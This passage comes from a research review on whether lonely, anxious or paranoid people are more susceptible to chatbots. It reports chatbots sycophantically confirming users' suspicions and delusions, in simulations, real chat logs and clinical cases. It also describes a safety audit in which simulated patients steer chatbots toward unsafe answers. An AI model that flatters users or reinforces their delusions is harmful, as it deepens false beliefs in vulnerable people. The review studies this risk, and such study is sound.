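| Socialising at the start, and time spent with ChatGPT | −0.09 | 0.8% |
| Time spent with ChatGPT, and change in socialising | −0.22 | 4.7% |
| Socialising at the start, and change in socialising | −0.07 | 0.5% |

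The last row seems inconsistent with the other two. Less sociable people used ChatGPT slightly more, and heavier use was associated with a fall in socialising, yet less sociable people tended to socialise more by the end. Phang and colleagues suggest that this increase may only be the usual drift of extreme scores towards the average.

Dohnány and colleagues attribute the bad outcomes to a subset of the most isolated participants. In the trial, those outcomes were more clearly linked to the heaviest users, and the first correlation is too weak to assume that these were also the most isolated participants.

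Lonelier participants' conversations with ChatGPT more often contained signs of emotion, such as asking for support or expressing affection. Phang and colleagues also automatically checked for such signs in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode outside the trial. Most users showed any particular sign rarely or never, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users could easily hide a large effect on such a small group.

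### Companionship and disclosure

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to say they used the platform mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more about themselves. They did not use it more intensively than others.

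Both links were weak. Social network size, age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform together explained about 3% of the variation in either outcome. Single people were slightly less likely than others to name companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. People may be poor judges of their own reasons, since only 12% chose companionship from a list but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner".

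People who used the platform mainly for companionship had lower well-being, by about half a standard deviation. The gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it a great deal. Among other users, more intensive use went with higher well-being. Why people use the platform seems to matter more than how much they use it, but a one-time survey can't show whether using it for companionship lowers well-being or unhappy people are more likely to seek companionship there.

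People who want more social connection may be more likely to see a chatbot as a person, but loneliness may not have the same effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. They expected both lonely people and people who wanted more social connection to anthropomorphise the chatbot more. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), people who wanted connection did anthropomorphise it more. Those who anthropomorphised it more also reported that it affected their interactions with other people more.

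Wanting connection is different from being lonely. The nurse might be lonely but too tired after a shift to want company, while a colleague with many friends might always be looking for more. In an experiment reported in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) had 46 people talk to a Replika character for 15 minutes. Those who already believed that AI can feel were more likely to see the character as a potential companion, and loneliness made little or no difference to that link. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference.

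### Does loneliness come first?

Loneliness and chatbot use may be linked because lonely people turn to chatbots, or because chatbots take up time that people would have spent with others. A third factor could also cause both. For example, a nurse's shifts could keep her away from her friends and leave her awake at hours when only a chatbot is available.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI use makes people lonelier. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

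The two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day break. This is a small effect, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. People who took the longer break also saw others in person more often. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey.

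Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of using AI. This supports the idea that chatbots give people fewer chances to check what they think. If the nurse asks a colleague about the charge on drivers, she may hear that night-shift hospital staff are exempt, or at least a different opinion. A chatbot can answer the same question without anyone else learning what she believes.

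The experiment has some weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up and may have guessed what the researchers expected. All were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. However, the researchers got similar results when they adjusted for this.

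Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the heaviest daily users benefited most from stopping, as they should have if heavy daily use causes loneliness. The poor outcomes of heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial may therefore be partly due to the circumstances that led them to use chatbots heavily. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more in Zhao's experiment, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines. The experiment shows that ordinary AI use can make people slightly lonelier, but lonely people may also turn to chatbots.

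### Social anxiety

People with social anxiety have a persistent fear of being judged by others, and often avoid them as a result. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* explains that a chatbot might appeal to them because it is always available, doesn't directly judge them and lets them set the pace. Dohnány and colleagues think such people may come to prefer chatbots to humans. That preference would leave them with fewer conversations in which someone could correct a mistaken belief, including the belief that other people will reject them.

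*Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use* draws on the older theory of compensatory internet use, which holds that people go online to relieve problems they have offline. Surveys generally fit this theory. For example, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 undergraduates for *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students* and examined whether loneliness might lead to problematic use through social anxiety and self-control.

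They measured everything at one time, so their data can't establish that order. Suppose the correlation between loneliness and social anxiety is 0.5, and the correlation between social anxiety and problematic use is 0.4. Loneliness and problematic use should then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, whether loneliness causes anxiety and anxiety causes problematic use, or problematic use causes anxiety and anxiety causes loneliness. The review *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* makes the same objection to most of this research, which does not show whether distress came before or after the use of AI.

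Repeated surveys can help show what happened first, but they don't rule out every other explanation. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed students three times, notes that social anxiety and loneliness may each make the other worse. A bad term could also make a student more anxious, lonelier and more reliant on a chatbot, without any of the three causing the others.

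Dependence is also different from frequent use. A student who asks a chatbot 20 programming questions a day may not care which chatbot answers, while another who talks to one for ten minutes before bed may be very upset to lose it. The surveys provide reasonable evidence that socially anxious people report more problematic use, but less evidence about how many hours these people spend with chatbots or how far a chatbot could change their opinions.

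### Attachment and friendlier chatbots

Attachment theory describes what people expect from close relationships. People with an anxious style fear being abandoned and look for reassurance, while those with an avoidant style are uncomfortable depending on others. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that both groups may be particularly responsive to chatbots that behave like companions. Anxious people could get reassurance at any hour, and avoidant people could confide in a chatbot without having to give anything in return.

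Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven students about ChatGPT. Students with different attachment styles all valued being able to talk without feeling judged. Those with a secure style used ChatGPT alongside support from other people, whereas avoidant students used it to keep some distance from people. An avoidant student might also be wary of ChatGPT's opinions, so a student who uses it in place of a friend won't necessarily give its advice as much weight as a friend's. The sample is too small to show how common these patterns are.

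Larger surveys have found that people with more attachment anxiety tend to be more emotionally attached to chatbots, anthropomorphise them more and use them in more problematic ways. The critical review of this research treats these as related traits with no established order.

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) studied which young people prefer a friendlier chatbot. They showed 284 American adolescents, aged 11 to 15, two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot said it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it was kind but pointed out that AI has no feelings. Both versions encouraged the student to talk to the group.

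| Adolescents' ratings (1 to 5) | Friendlier chatbot | Chatbot that said it has no feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, although the chatbots' average scores differ more for helpfulness than for trust. Adolescents who preferred the friendlier chatbot had poorer relationships with their families and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other one or liked both.

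This study is some of the better evidence that friendly chatbots appeal most to people who lack support, because all the adolescents judged the same two conversations. But they only read the conversations, and liking a chatbot in a transcript is very different from depending on one. The study also didn't test whether those who preferred the friendlier chatbot would be more likely to follow its advice. They might be, since they probably trusted it more, but the experiments on agreement and warmth showed that people can like a chatbot more without changing their minds more.

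### Autistic traits

Autism involves differences in social communication. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that people with autistic traits might be more likely to anthropomorphise chatbots and to use them in place of conversations they find difficult. These suggestions concern how people relate to chatbots, and don't imply that autistic people more readily believe what chatbots tell them.

Calling autistic people gullible would need separate evidence, and there is no good evidence of this kind about chatbots. Some autistic people find it hard to tell when another person is being sarcastic or has a hidden motive, but this may matter less with a chatbot, which gives everyone few of the facial expressions and gestures that might reveal a motive. Knowing the subject probably protects people better than reading social cues does, so an autistic person with a long-standing interest in public transport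 might be especially hard to mislead about buses.

Gullibility also involves being poor at telling true claims from false ones, not just changing one's mind easily. Suppose a chatbot makes true and false claims to two groups. One group accepts 80% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones, and the other accepts 70% and 40%. The first group is easier to persuade, but both are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, because each accepts true claims 30 percentage points more often. An experiment that used only false claims would make the first group look more gullible.

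Existing studies include too few autistic people to show whether they are more susceptible. Kim and colleagues' sample, for instance, included only 15 adolescents with an autism diagnosis. Researchers also need to ask autistic people what they use chatbots for, because the same behaviour can have opposite effects. Someone who asks a chatbot what a manager's vague email means might be doing so to avoid speaking to the manager, or might be preparing for a meeting and end up talking to people more.

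### Relief and practice

Chatbots can also help people with social difficulties. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when people felt heard. In structured mental health programmes, chatbots have reduced anxiety and improved well-being, and lonelier people and those with less support tended to benefit more. Banks and Li cite evidence that talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness in the short term as much as talking to a person does.

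These benefits may explain why people keep returning to a chatbot that they know is artificial. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions in which people described turning to AI when they were sad or isolated and lacked enough support. Many valued it as a companion while understanding that it was a machine, and some stressed that relationships with people matter more. Reminding such people that they are talking to an AI might therefore change very little.

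Chatbots can also give people with social difficulties a way to practise social situations. *VChatter* (2025) describes a system that uses AI characters for exposure therapy, in which people gradually face situations they fear. After using it, participants' average score on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from 57.9 to 52.2, and their loneliness score fell from 48.1 to 45.8. One participant, who had almost no social experience because of anxiety, became less afraid after practising conversations with strangers. The comparison had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from the passage of time or from expecting to get better.

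Such practice also influences people, because it aims to change beliefs like "strangers will laugh at me". But the user has chosen this change and can test the new belief by talking to real strangers. If anxious people are easier to mislead because they are more open to a chatbot, that openness may also make them easier to help.

The benefits seem to fade or disappear over longer periods. The three-week Replika trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and its word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also found no clear social benefit from friendly chatbots over a month. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* describes earlier research on a vicious circle in which loneliness led people to AI companions and continued use deepened their isolation.

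These results are compatible, because a conversation can comfort someone for a while without giving them more human company. The comparisons also differ, since the short experiments show what happens when a lonely person gets a chatbot to talk to, whereas Zhao's team took a general assistant away from people who mostly used it for work. Neither kind of study shows what would happen to a very isolated person who lost their only regular source of conversation.

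### Does each conversation change their minds more?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a chatbot changes the beliefs of people with social difficulties more than other people's. The closest evidence is from Sabour and colleagues, who found no significant link between social support and harmful choices, but their analysis didn't isolate the effect of manipulation.

Attachment might lead to persuasion through trust. Jones and colleagues found that people were much more likely to accept a wrong answer from an assistant after seeing it give several right ones. If the nurse talks to a chatbot every evening, she has many more chances to see it get things right, and may come to trust it too much. But this would result from how often she uses it, and a sociable colleague with the same experience might trust it just as much.

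Seeing a chatbot as a person may affect people's beliefs less than seeing it as intelligent. Dohnány and colleagues say direct evidence on this is limited, but they cite a study of general knowledge questions in which people's beliefs shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent. Seeing it as conscious was a poorer predictor. A lonely person could therefore be fond of a chatbot and still doubt its factual claims. Social anxiety might work differently, since *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* examines perceived intelligence as a link between students' anxiety and their trust in chatbots.

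Social difficulties could also affect how long persuasion lasts. Suppose a chatbot shifts the opinions of a lonely person and a sociable person by 8 points each. The sociable person discusses the subject with friends who disagree, and a month later only 2 points of the shift remain. The lonely person hears no objections, and 5 points remain. An experiment that measured opinions only straight after the conversation would not detect this difference.

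To test this, researchers could measure loneliness, social anxiety, attachment style and autistic traits, then randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or an unrelated one. They would need to measure opinions right after the conversation and again a month later. If a quarter of the participants were lonely, detecting a 4-point difference between them and the rest would take about 2,350 people at the final survey, on the same assumptions as for other traits.

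Although researchers can't assign people to be lonely, they could test whether attachment itself makes people easier to persuade by having them use either a friendly or an impersonal chatbot for several weeks before it tries to persuade them. Kirk and colleagues' unpublished results may help to answer this question.

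## Are people who are sensitive to threat more susceptible?

People who are sensitive to threat notice danger or hostility quickly, expect it more often than others do and react to it more strongly. Many are simply anxious, while people with paranoia believe that others mean them harm. A chatbot might influence such users by stressing danger when it has information that they are anxious, or by agreeing when they voice a suspicion. Stressing danger for this reason is a form of tailoring, while agreeing requires no information about the user beyond the suspicion.

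### Messages written for anxious readers

In *Personalized Persuasion* (2012), Jacob Hirsh, Sonia Kang and Galen Bodenhausen tested an advert written for anxious people. It was one of five for the same phone, each aimed at one of the five main personality traits, and 324 people rated them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*, the advert for people high in neuroticism read "Stay safe and secure with the XPhone," while the one for extraverts promised excitement. People rated each advert as more effective if it matched their personality.

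Participants rated whether each advert seemed persuasive and whether they would buy the phone after seeing it, but nobody had to buy anything. All five adverts targeted a trait, so the experiment couldn't show whether any of them would be more persuasive than a general one. The advert for anxious people offered reassurance and didn't try to frighten them. A campaign for the charge on drivers could reassure the nurse by promising a safe bus home at six in the morning, or frighten her with a story about a pedestrian hit by a speeding car. Even if she likes the promise, the story might not persuade her.

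Most experiments with language models have not tailored messages to anxious readers. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, did not write adverts for neuroticism because a message for emotionally stable people should appeal to anxious people too. An anxious traveller, for example, might well prefer an advert that promises a relaxing weekend. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* covers only the other four Big Five traits. Meguellati and colleagues included neuroticism and found that a language model's adverts did about as well as human experts' among people with the matching trait. Both sets of adverts targeted the trait, so the comparison doesn't show whether anxious readers would prefer them to a general advert.

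Matz's team came closest to testing a focus on danger, using messages about exercise. One message was aimed at people who focus on preventing bad outcomes, and the other at people who focus on achieving good ones. Among 192 people, each standard deviation of difference in this focus was associated with a preference for the matching message that was only 0.12 standard deviations stronger (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.27). This result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. People can also be careful to prevent problems without being anxious.

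A frightening message might even put anxious people off, because they may avoid thinking about it or dismiss it as biased. In the charity experiment by Genç and colleagues, pessimistic chatbots tended to raise more money, but personality made no clear difference to donations. To show that anxious people are more susceptible to frightening messages, researchers would need an experiment in which adding fear made a message more persuasive, and did so more for anxious people than for calm people.

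### When a chatbot confirms a suspicion

Suppose the nurse's colleagues go to lunch without her, and she asks a chatbot whether they are leaving her out. It replies that her feeling makes sense and that people often exclude others this way. She takes this as an outside opinion, although the chatbot's only information about the situation came from her. Her next message sounds more certain. The prompt now includes both that message and the chatbot's earlier agreement, which makes further agreement more likely.

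Dohnány and colleagues call this process bidirectional belief amplification. They compare it to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In their account, the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to adapt to the conversation combine with the user's confirmation bias. An emotional bond with the chatbot can make the user less sceptical.

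To illustrate the idea, the researchers simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played an employee with a given level of paranoia and another played the chatbot. The employee opened each conversation by saying that the team hadn't invited them to lunch, that it felt intentional, and that they might be overthinking it. The chatbot was given one of six personas, ranging from one that encouraged paranoia to one that asked questions. The two copies talked for ten turns, and a third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

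More paranoid messages from the chatbot tended to be followed by more paranoid messages from the employee, with a coefficient of 0.374. The employee's influence on the chatbot was slightly stronger, at 0.450. Both estimates adjust for differences between pairs of personas, how far the conversation had gone, and each speaker's earlier paranoia.

The employee and the chatbot can raise each other's paranoia without causing a runaway spiral. If the coefficients are in rating points, a one-point rise in the employee's paranoia raises the chatbot's by 0.45 points, which in turn raises the employee's by about 0.17 points (0.45 × 0.374). The effect would soon fade unless earlier paranoia also persisted.

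The simulation can't show how people respond, because no people took part. A language model playing a paranoid employee writes whatever its instructions and the preceding text make likely. If the chatbot mentions a plot, a paranoid reply becomes more likely even though nobody has been convinced. A real employee might find the idea absurd, ask a colleague about the lunch, or forget it by the next morning.

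The researchers also chose the chatbot's personas, so the results don't show how often an ordinary chatbot would encourage such a suspicion. Because the same model wrote and rated the messages, any oddity in how it expresses or recognises paranoia could affect both sides of the conversation. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users tell us little about how people think, and see the results mainly as evidence of how a chatbot adapts to paranoia. Simulated users are better suited to studying chatbot behaviour, and *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) uses simulated patients for safety audits.

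### Do suspicious people weigh evidence differently?

The loop could affect anyone, but Dohnány and colleagues expect it to affect people with mental health conditions more. One reason is a bias called jumping to conclusions, in which people form firm beliefs on very little evidence. Psychologists often test for it by drawing beads from one of two jars and asking people to decide which jar they came from. If one jar is 60% red and the other is 40% red, the chance that two red beads came from the mostly red jar is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, so someone who decides at that point has nearly a one in three chance of being wrong.

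Augustin and colleagues report that research has linked this bias to forming delusions. They also describe overmentalising, which means reading too much intention into what others do. Brain-imaging studies of paranoia have found signs of an overactive tendency to detect intentions. Someone with both biases who was left out of one lunch might decide that their colleagues had excluded them on purpose.

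This research mostly concerns people who already have a psychotic illness, and it doesn't measure how much a chatbot persuades them. Augustin and colleagues doubt that the same biases explain delusions in people who were previously healthy. In previously healthy people, ordinary confirmation bias or openness to social influence may matter more.

Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, offer a more general account. They treat a chatbot's answer as testimony, which people weigh against what they already believe. A simple version of this is:

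- new belief = old belief + *w* × (chatbot's view − old belief)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the chatbot seems reliable and smaller when the person's existing belief is strong. Suppose the nurse rates the chance that her colleagues excluded her at 30 out of 100, and the chatbot's answer amounts to a rating of 80. With a weight of 0.2, she moves to 40. An anxious colleague in the same position might start at 50, give the answer a weight of 0.4, and move to 62. A third nurse might also start at 50 but distrust AI and give the answer a weight of only 0.05, which would move her to 51.5.

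Sensitivity to threat could therefore make people easier or harder to influence. It may raise their initial suspicion, make a confirming answer seem more convincing, or make them distrust the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues note that people who jump to conclusions may give too much weight to new information. If so, an innocent explanation for the lunch should also persuade them quickly. But contradicting an established delusion often doesn't work, so this bias can't be the whole explanation.

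People without biases may also be at risk. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs perfectly in response to evidence. In simulations, a sycophantic chatbot could still lead this user into a delusional spiral. Such chatbots can invent evidence that supports the user's view, and good reasoning offers limited protection against bad information. The model doesn't show that biases are unimportant in real people.

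### The loop in real conversations

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most of these people came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The researchers used a language model to label messages that expressed belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages this way.

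The researchers then estimated how earlier delusional messages changed the odds that the next message would also be delusional. In their statistical model, each delusional message has an effect on later messages that gradually fades, and the effects of several messages can add up. The table shows their average estimates as changes in odds. The half-life is the number of messages the influenced speaker sends before the effect of a single message fades by half.

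| Influence | Average increase in odds | Half-life (messages) |
|---|---|---|
| User on their own later messages | 48% | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on user | 46% | 0.81 |
| User on chatbot | 27% | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 197% | 2.52 |

A user's delusional message had a much stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than a delusional message from the chatbot had on the user, but the effect faded faster. After about two turns, the chatbot influenced the user more than the user influenced the chatbot. The chatbot's influence on its own later answers was the largest overall, and once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. Sycophancy may therefore start a spiral that the chatbot then sustains by staying consistent with its earlier answers.

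A model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the logs much better than one in which it didn't. This is stronger evidence than the simulation provides, because real people wrote half of each conversation, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the change. Someone who is becoming convinced of a plot might ask leading questions before stating the belief openly. If the chatbot agrees with what the questions imply, its delusional messages will come before the user's even if they have no effect on the user. Mehta and colleagues point out that the best test would be to vary the chatbot's behaviour at random, but deliberately prolonging people's delusions would be unethical.

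The labels were also imperfect. When the language model marked a user message as delusional, human raters agreed about two thirds of the time. Everyone in the sample had experienced delusions, so the study can't show how they differed from people who had similar conversations without experiencing delusions.

Sensitivity to threat may explain only some delusional spirals, because many of the delusions weren't about danger. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 19 people's logs. Nine people's logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Only three people felt that someone was watching them.

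### What clinical reports can show

Doctors have described similar cases. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, summarise the case of a 26-year-old woman in the United States with no history of psychosis. After long conversations with a chatbot, she came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which could have contributed.

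Augustin and colleagues add that she relapsed when she returned to the chatbot after stopping antipsychotic medication. Stopping the medication could also have caused the relapse, so it is weaker evidence against the chatbot than it would otherwise be. Drugs also make the chatbot's role harder to judge in other cases, including the one in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026).

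A larger set of cases comes from Denmark, where researchers searched psychiatric notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that the most common harms were delusions, suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and self-harm. The Human Line Project, the support group that supplied many of Mehta's logs, has collected almost 300 cases of people who became highly confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

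These numbers show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or how often the chatbot caused it. If one adult in 10,000 develops a first episode of psychosis each year, then 80,000 of 800 million chatbot users would do so even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would talk to a chatbot about their delusions, and their doctors might reasonably suspect a connection. To find out whether chatbots raise the risk, researchers would need to compare similar people who use them to different degrees, starting before anyone becomes ill.

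OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The estimate comes from automated analysis of conversations, which can misclassify what people write. It also includes anyone who shows such signs, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them.

Morrin and colleagues say people often use chatbots more intensively before their beliefs become firmer, but this timing can also be misleading. Heavy use could strengthen delusions, or someone whose world is starting to feel strange and frightening could turn to a chatbot for reassurance. The researchers think that in most cases a chatbot helps to trigger or sustain a change in belief but is not its only cause. People in the reported cases often had a history of psychotic symptoms, unstable moods, insomnia or isolation,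 but nobody has yet measured these risk factors across the population.

### Who takes suspicions to a chatbot?

Surveys can reach people who are prone to paranoia but aren't ill. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25. Of these, 846 had used generative AI and passed the survey's checks. A questionnaire about unusual experiences and the distress they caused placed 241 of these users in an elevated-risk group. A high score suggests that someone should have a proper assessment, but it is not a diagnosis.

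| Response | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| AI helps them learn how people are spying on them | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Someone is using AI to monitor them secretly | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| AI tries to control their behaviour | 13.7% | 4.1% |

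People at elevated risk used generative AI more often than others and were more likely to see it as a friend or therapist, though they were no more likely to have tried it and their sessions weren't clearly longer. Susceptibility depends partly on how often people use a chatbot, so more frequent use could make them more susceptible overall, even if each conversation affected them no more than it affected others.

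The survey also provides some evidence that they use chatbots to explore their suspicions. About one in six said that AI had given them facts about people working to harm them. But they may have asked because they already believed this, and the survey doesn't show what the chatbot told them. The risk questionnaire also overlaps with the questions about AI, so someone who believes that others are spying on them is likely to score highly on both, whether or not AI has changed what they think.

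The last two rows of the table show that distrust of AI was more common in the elevated-risk group, but that this group also used AI more. These results bear on the opposite prediction, that suspicious people will distrust chatbots and resist them. Some people may distrust the company behind a chatbot and still rely on its answers about their neighbours. The published percentages don't show how often the same person did both.

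Researchers could test this without strengthening anyone's delusions. They could measure how paranoid and anxious people are, then ask them about a minor event with no clear explanation, such as a colleague not returning a greeting. Half would discuss it with an ordinary chatbot and half with one that suggested several explanations. If the extra explanations reduced suspicion most among paranoid people, that would suggest they are particularly sensitive to what a chatbot says. Buck and Maheux classified 28% of their full sample as at elevated risk. With that share and the assumptions used in the earlier calculations, detecting a 4-point difference between the groups would take about 2,200 people.

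### When the chatbot disagrees

People who believe in conspiracy theories provide another way to test whether suspicion makes people resist persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a chatbot argue against it. Participants became substantially less confident in the theory. About 15% had chosen the assassination of President Kennedy, which probably has little effect on their lives, and only about 8% had chosen a theory about health.

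Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method with a more personal subject. Their final sample was 554 people in the UK and the US who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Each person described a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 and gave evidence for it. Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against the theory for three rounds. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, such as a trainee journalist. A control group instead talked to the AI about their experiences with the fire department.

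People who knew they were talking to an AI lost an average of 7.1 points of confidence on a 0 to 100 scale, while the control group gained 0.8. The persuasive effect was therefore 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 10.4). About 12% of the AI group went from believing the theory to doubting it, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group.

Suspicion of the source did seem to reduce the persuasive effect, which was 13.8 points among people who thought they were talking to a person. People saw the openly artificial chatbot as less neutral and as a greater threat to their freedom to decide and their self-image. Of these three ratings, only neutrality clearly helped to explain the difference in persuasion. But people gave the ratings after the conversation, so they may have called the chatbot biased because they disliked its arguments.

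The difference in effect between the two labels is less certain than it looks. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a person, but nobody in the AI group could be removed for that reason. Those removed may have been the most suspicious participants, and excluding them could have made the human label look more effective. In an earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues on conspiracy theories in general, the label made no meaningful difference.

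These results contradict the strongest version of the prediction, that suspicious people won't listen to a chatbot at all. They also suggest that responses varied widely between people. In the AI group, changes in confidence had a standard deviation of 16.7 points, compared with 5.8 in the control group. If the conversation had moved everyone equally, the two figures should have been about the same. The standard deviation of the effect across people must have been at least 16.7 − 5.8, or about 11 points, unless arguing with the chatbot made people's ratings less consistent. The study measured neither anxiety nor paranoia, so it can't show whether these traits explain the differences.

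Believing a conspiracy theory is also different from being paranoid. Someone can think that drug companies hid evidence about a vaccine without feeling personally in danger. Ballot and colleagues only included people who had used chatbots before, which probably excluded those who distrust AI most. They instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's belief, while the chatbots in the delusional conversations often endorsed the users' beliefs. An ordinary chatbot could do either, so its effect on a suspicious person may depend as much on its answer as on how suspicious the person is.

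## What protects the users most at risk?

Most proposed safeguards for lonely, anxious or paranoid users try to change what the chatbot says. Others limit what it remembers, remind users that it isn't human, or ban companies from exploiting these users. Researchers have tested some of these measures on chatbots, but no published trial appears to have shown that any of them protects vulnerable people.

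### An audit with simulated patients

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for the conversations in which chatbots give vulnerable users the worst answers. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Another language model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five psychological vulnerabilities with one of six aims. It had instructions to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards an unsafe answer. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each chatbot, 810 in total.

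A further model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 measures, such as reinforcing delusions or inviting dependence. The main measure was "concerning behaviour", on which 10 meant clearly harmful:

| Concern about the answers | User's vulnerability | User's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Psychosis, mania | Glorify an extreme state, depend on the chatbot, or get help with a risky action |
| Middle | Depression, insecure attachment | Have a belief confirmed, or play down symptoms |
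| Lowest | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Get reassurance or quick relief |

The safety of the answers also depended on the combination of a user's condition and aim. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder mostly got safe answers, but less often when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky. Simulated healthy users with the same six aims got safer answers than the vulnerable ones. Concern also rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis.

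The kind of harm also differed by condition. With psychosis and mania, the problem was more often open harm to others or stigma, while with the other three conditions it was more often dependence, avoidance or endless reassurance. A change that helps one group could therefore hurt another. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' example, making a chatbot more empathetic might stop it from enabling harm but encourage people to depend on it.

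Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude models also played the users and did the scoring, which might have favoured Claude. When GPT-5 was used for both tasks instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9, but this second audit did not include the other chatbots.

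The researchers also tested a safeguard. In 482 conversations, they took the first reply that scored at least 7, had a model rewrite it more safely, and continued the conversation from both versions. The chatbot's next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower after the rewrite than after the original, with no clear sign of the benefit fading. That is a small gain on a ten-point scale, but a company that checked replies this way would also spare the user the original harmful reply.

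Simulated patients can show what a chatbot writes, but not whether it harms anyone. About 60% of these conversations contained a reply that scored 7 or more, but the share in ordinary use could be much lower because most real patients aren't trying to provoke an unsafe answer. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", which seems too strong for a test designed to find failures. They also tested the models without the memory, standing instructions and safety filters that companies add to their products, any of which could change the result.

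To check the scores, 27 doctors rated a sample of the exchanges. They found most of the users' messages realistic. Their safety ratings correlated at 0.49 with the model's and only 0.41 with each other's. The automatic scores were therefore about as good as another doctor's opinion, but the doctors often disagreed about what was unsafe. None reported being a psychiatrist, though 17 didn't give a specialty. The doctors' ratings were part of Microsoft's product development, and Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

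### Turning a statement into a question

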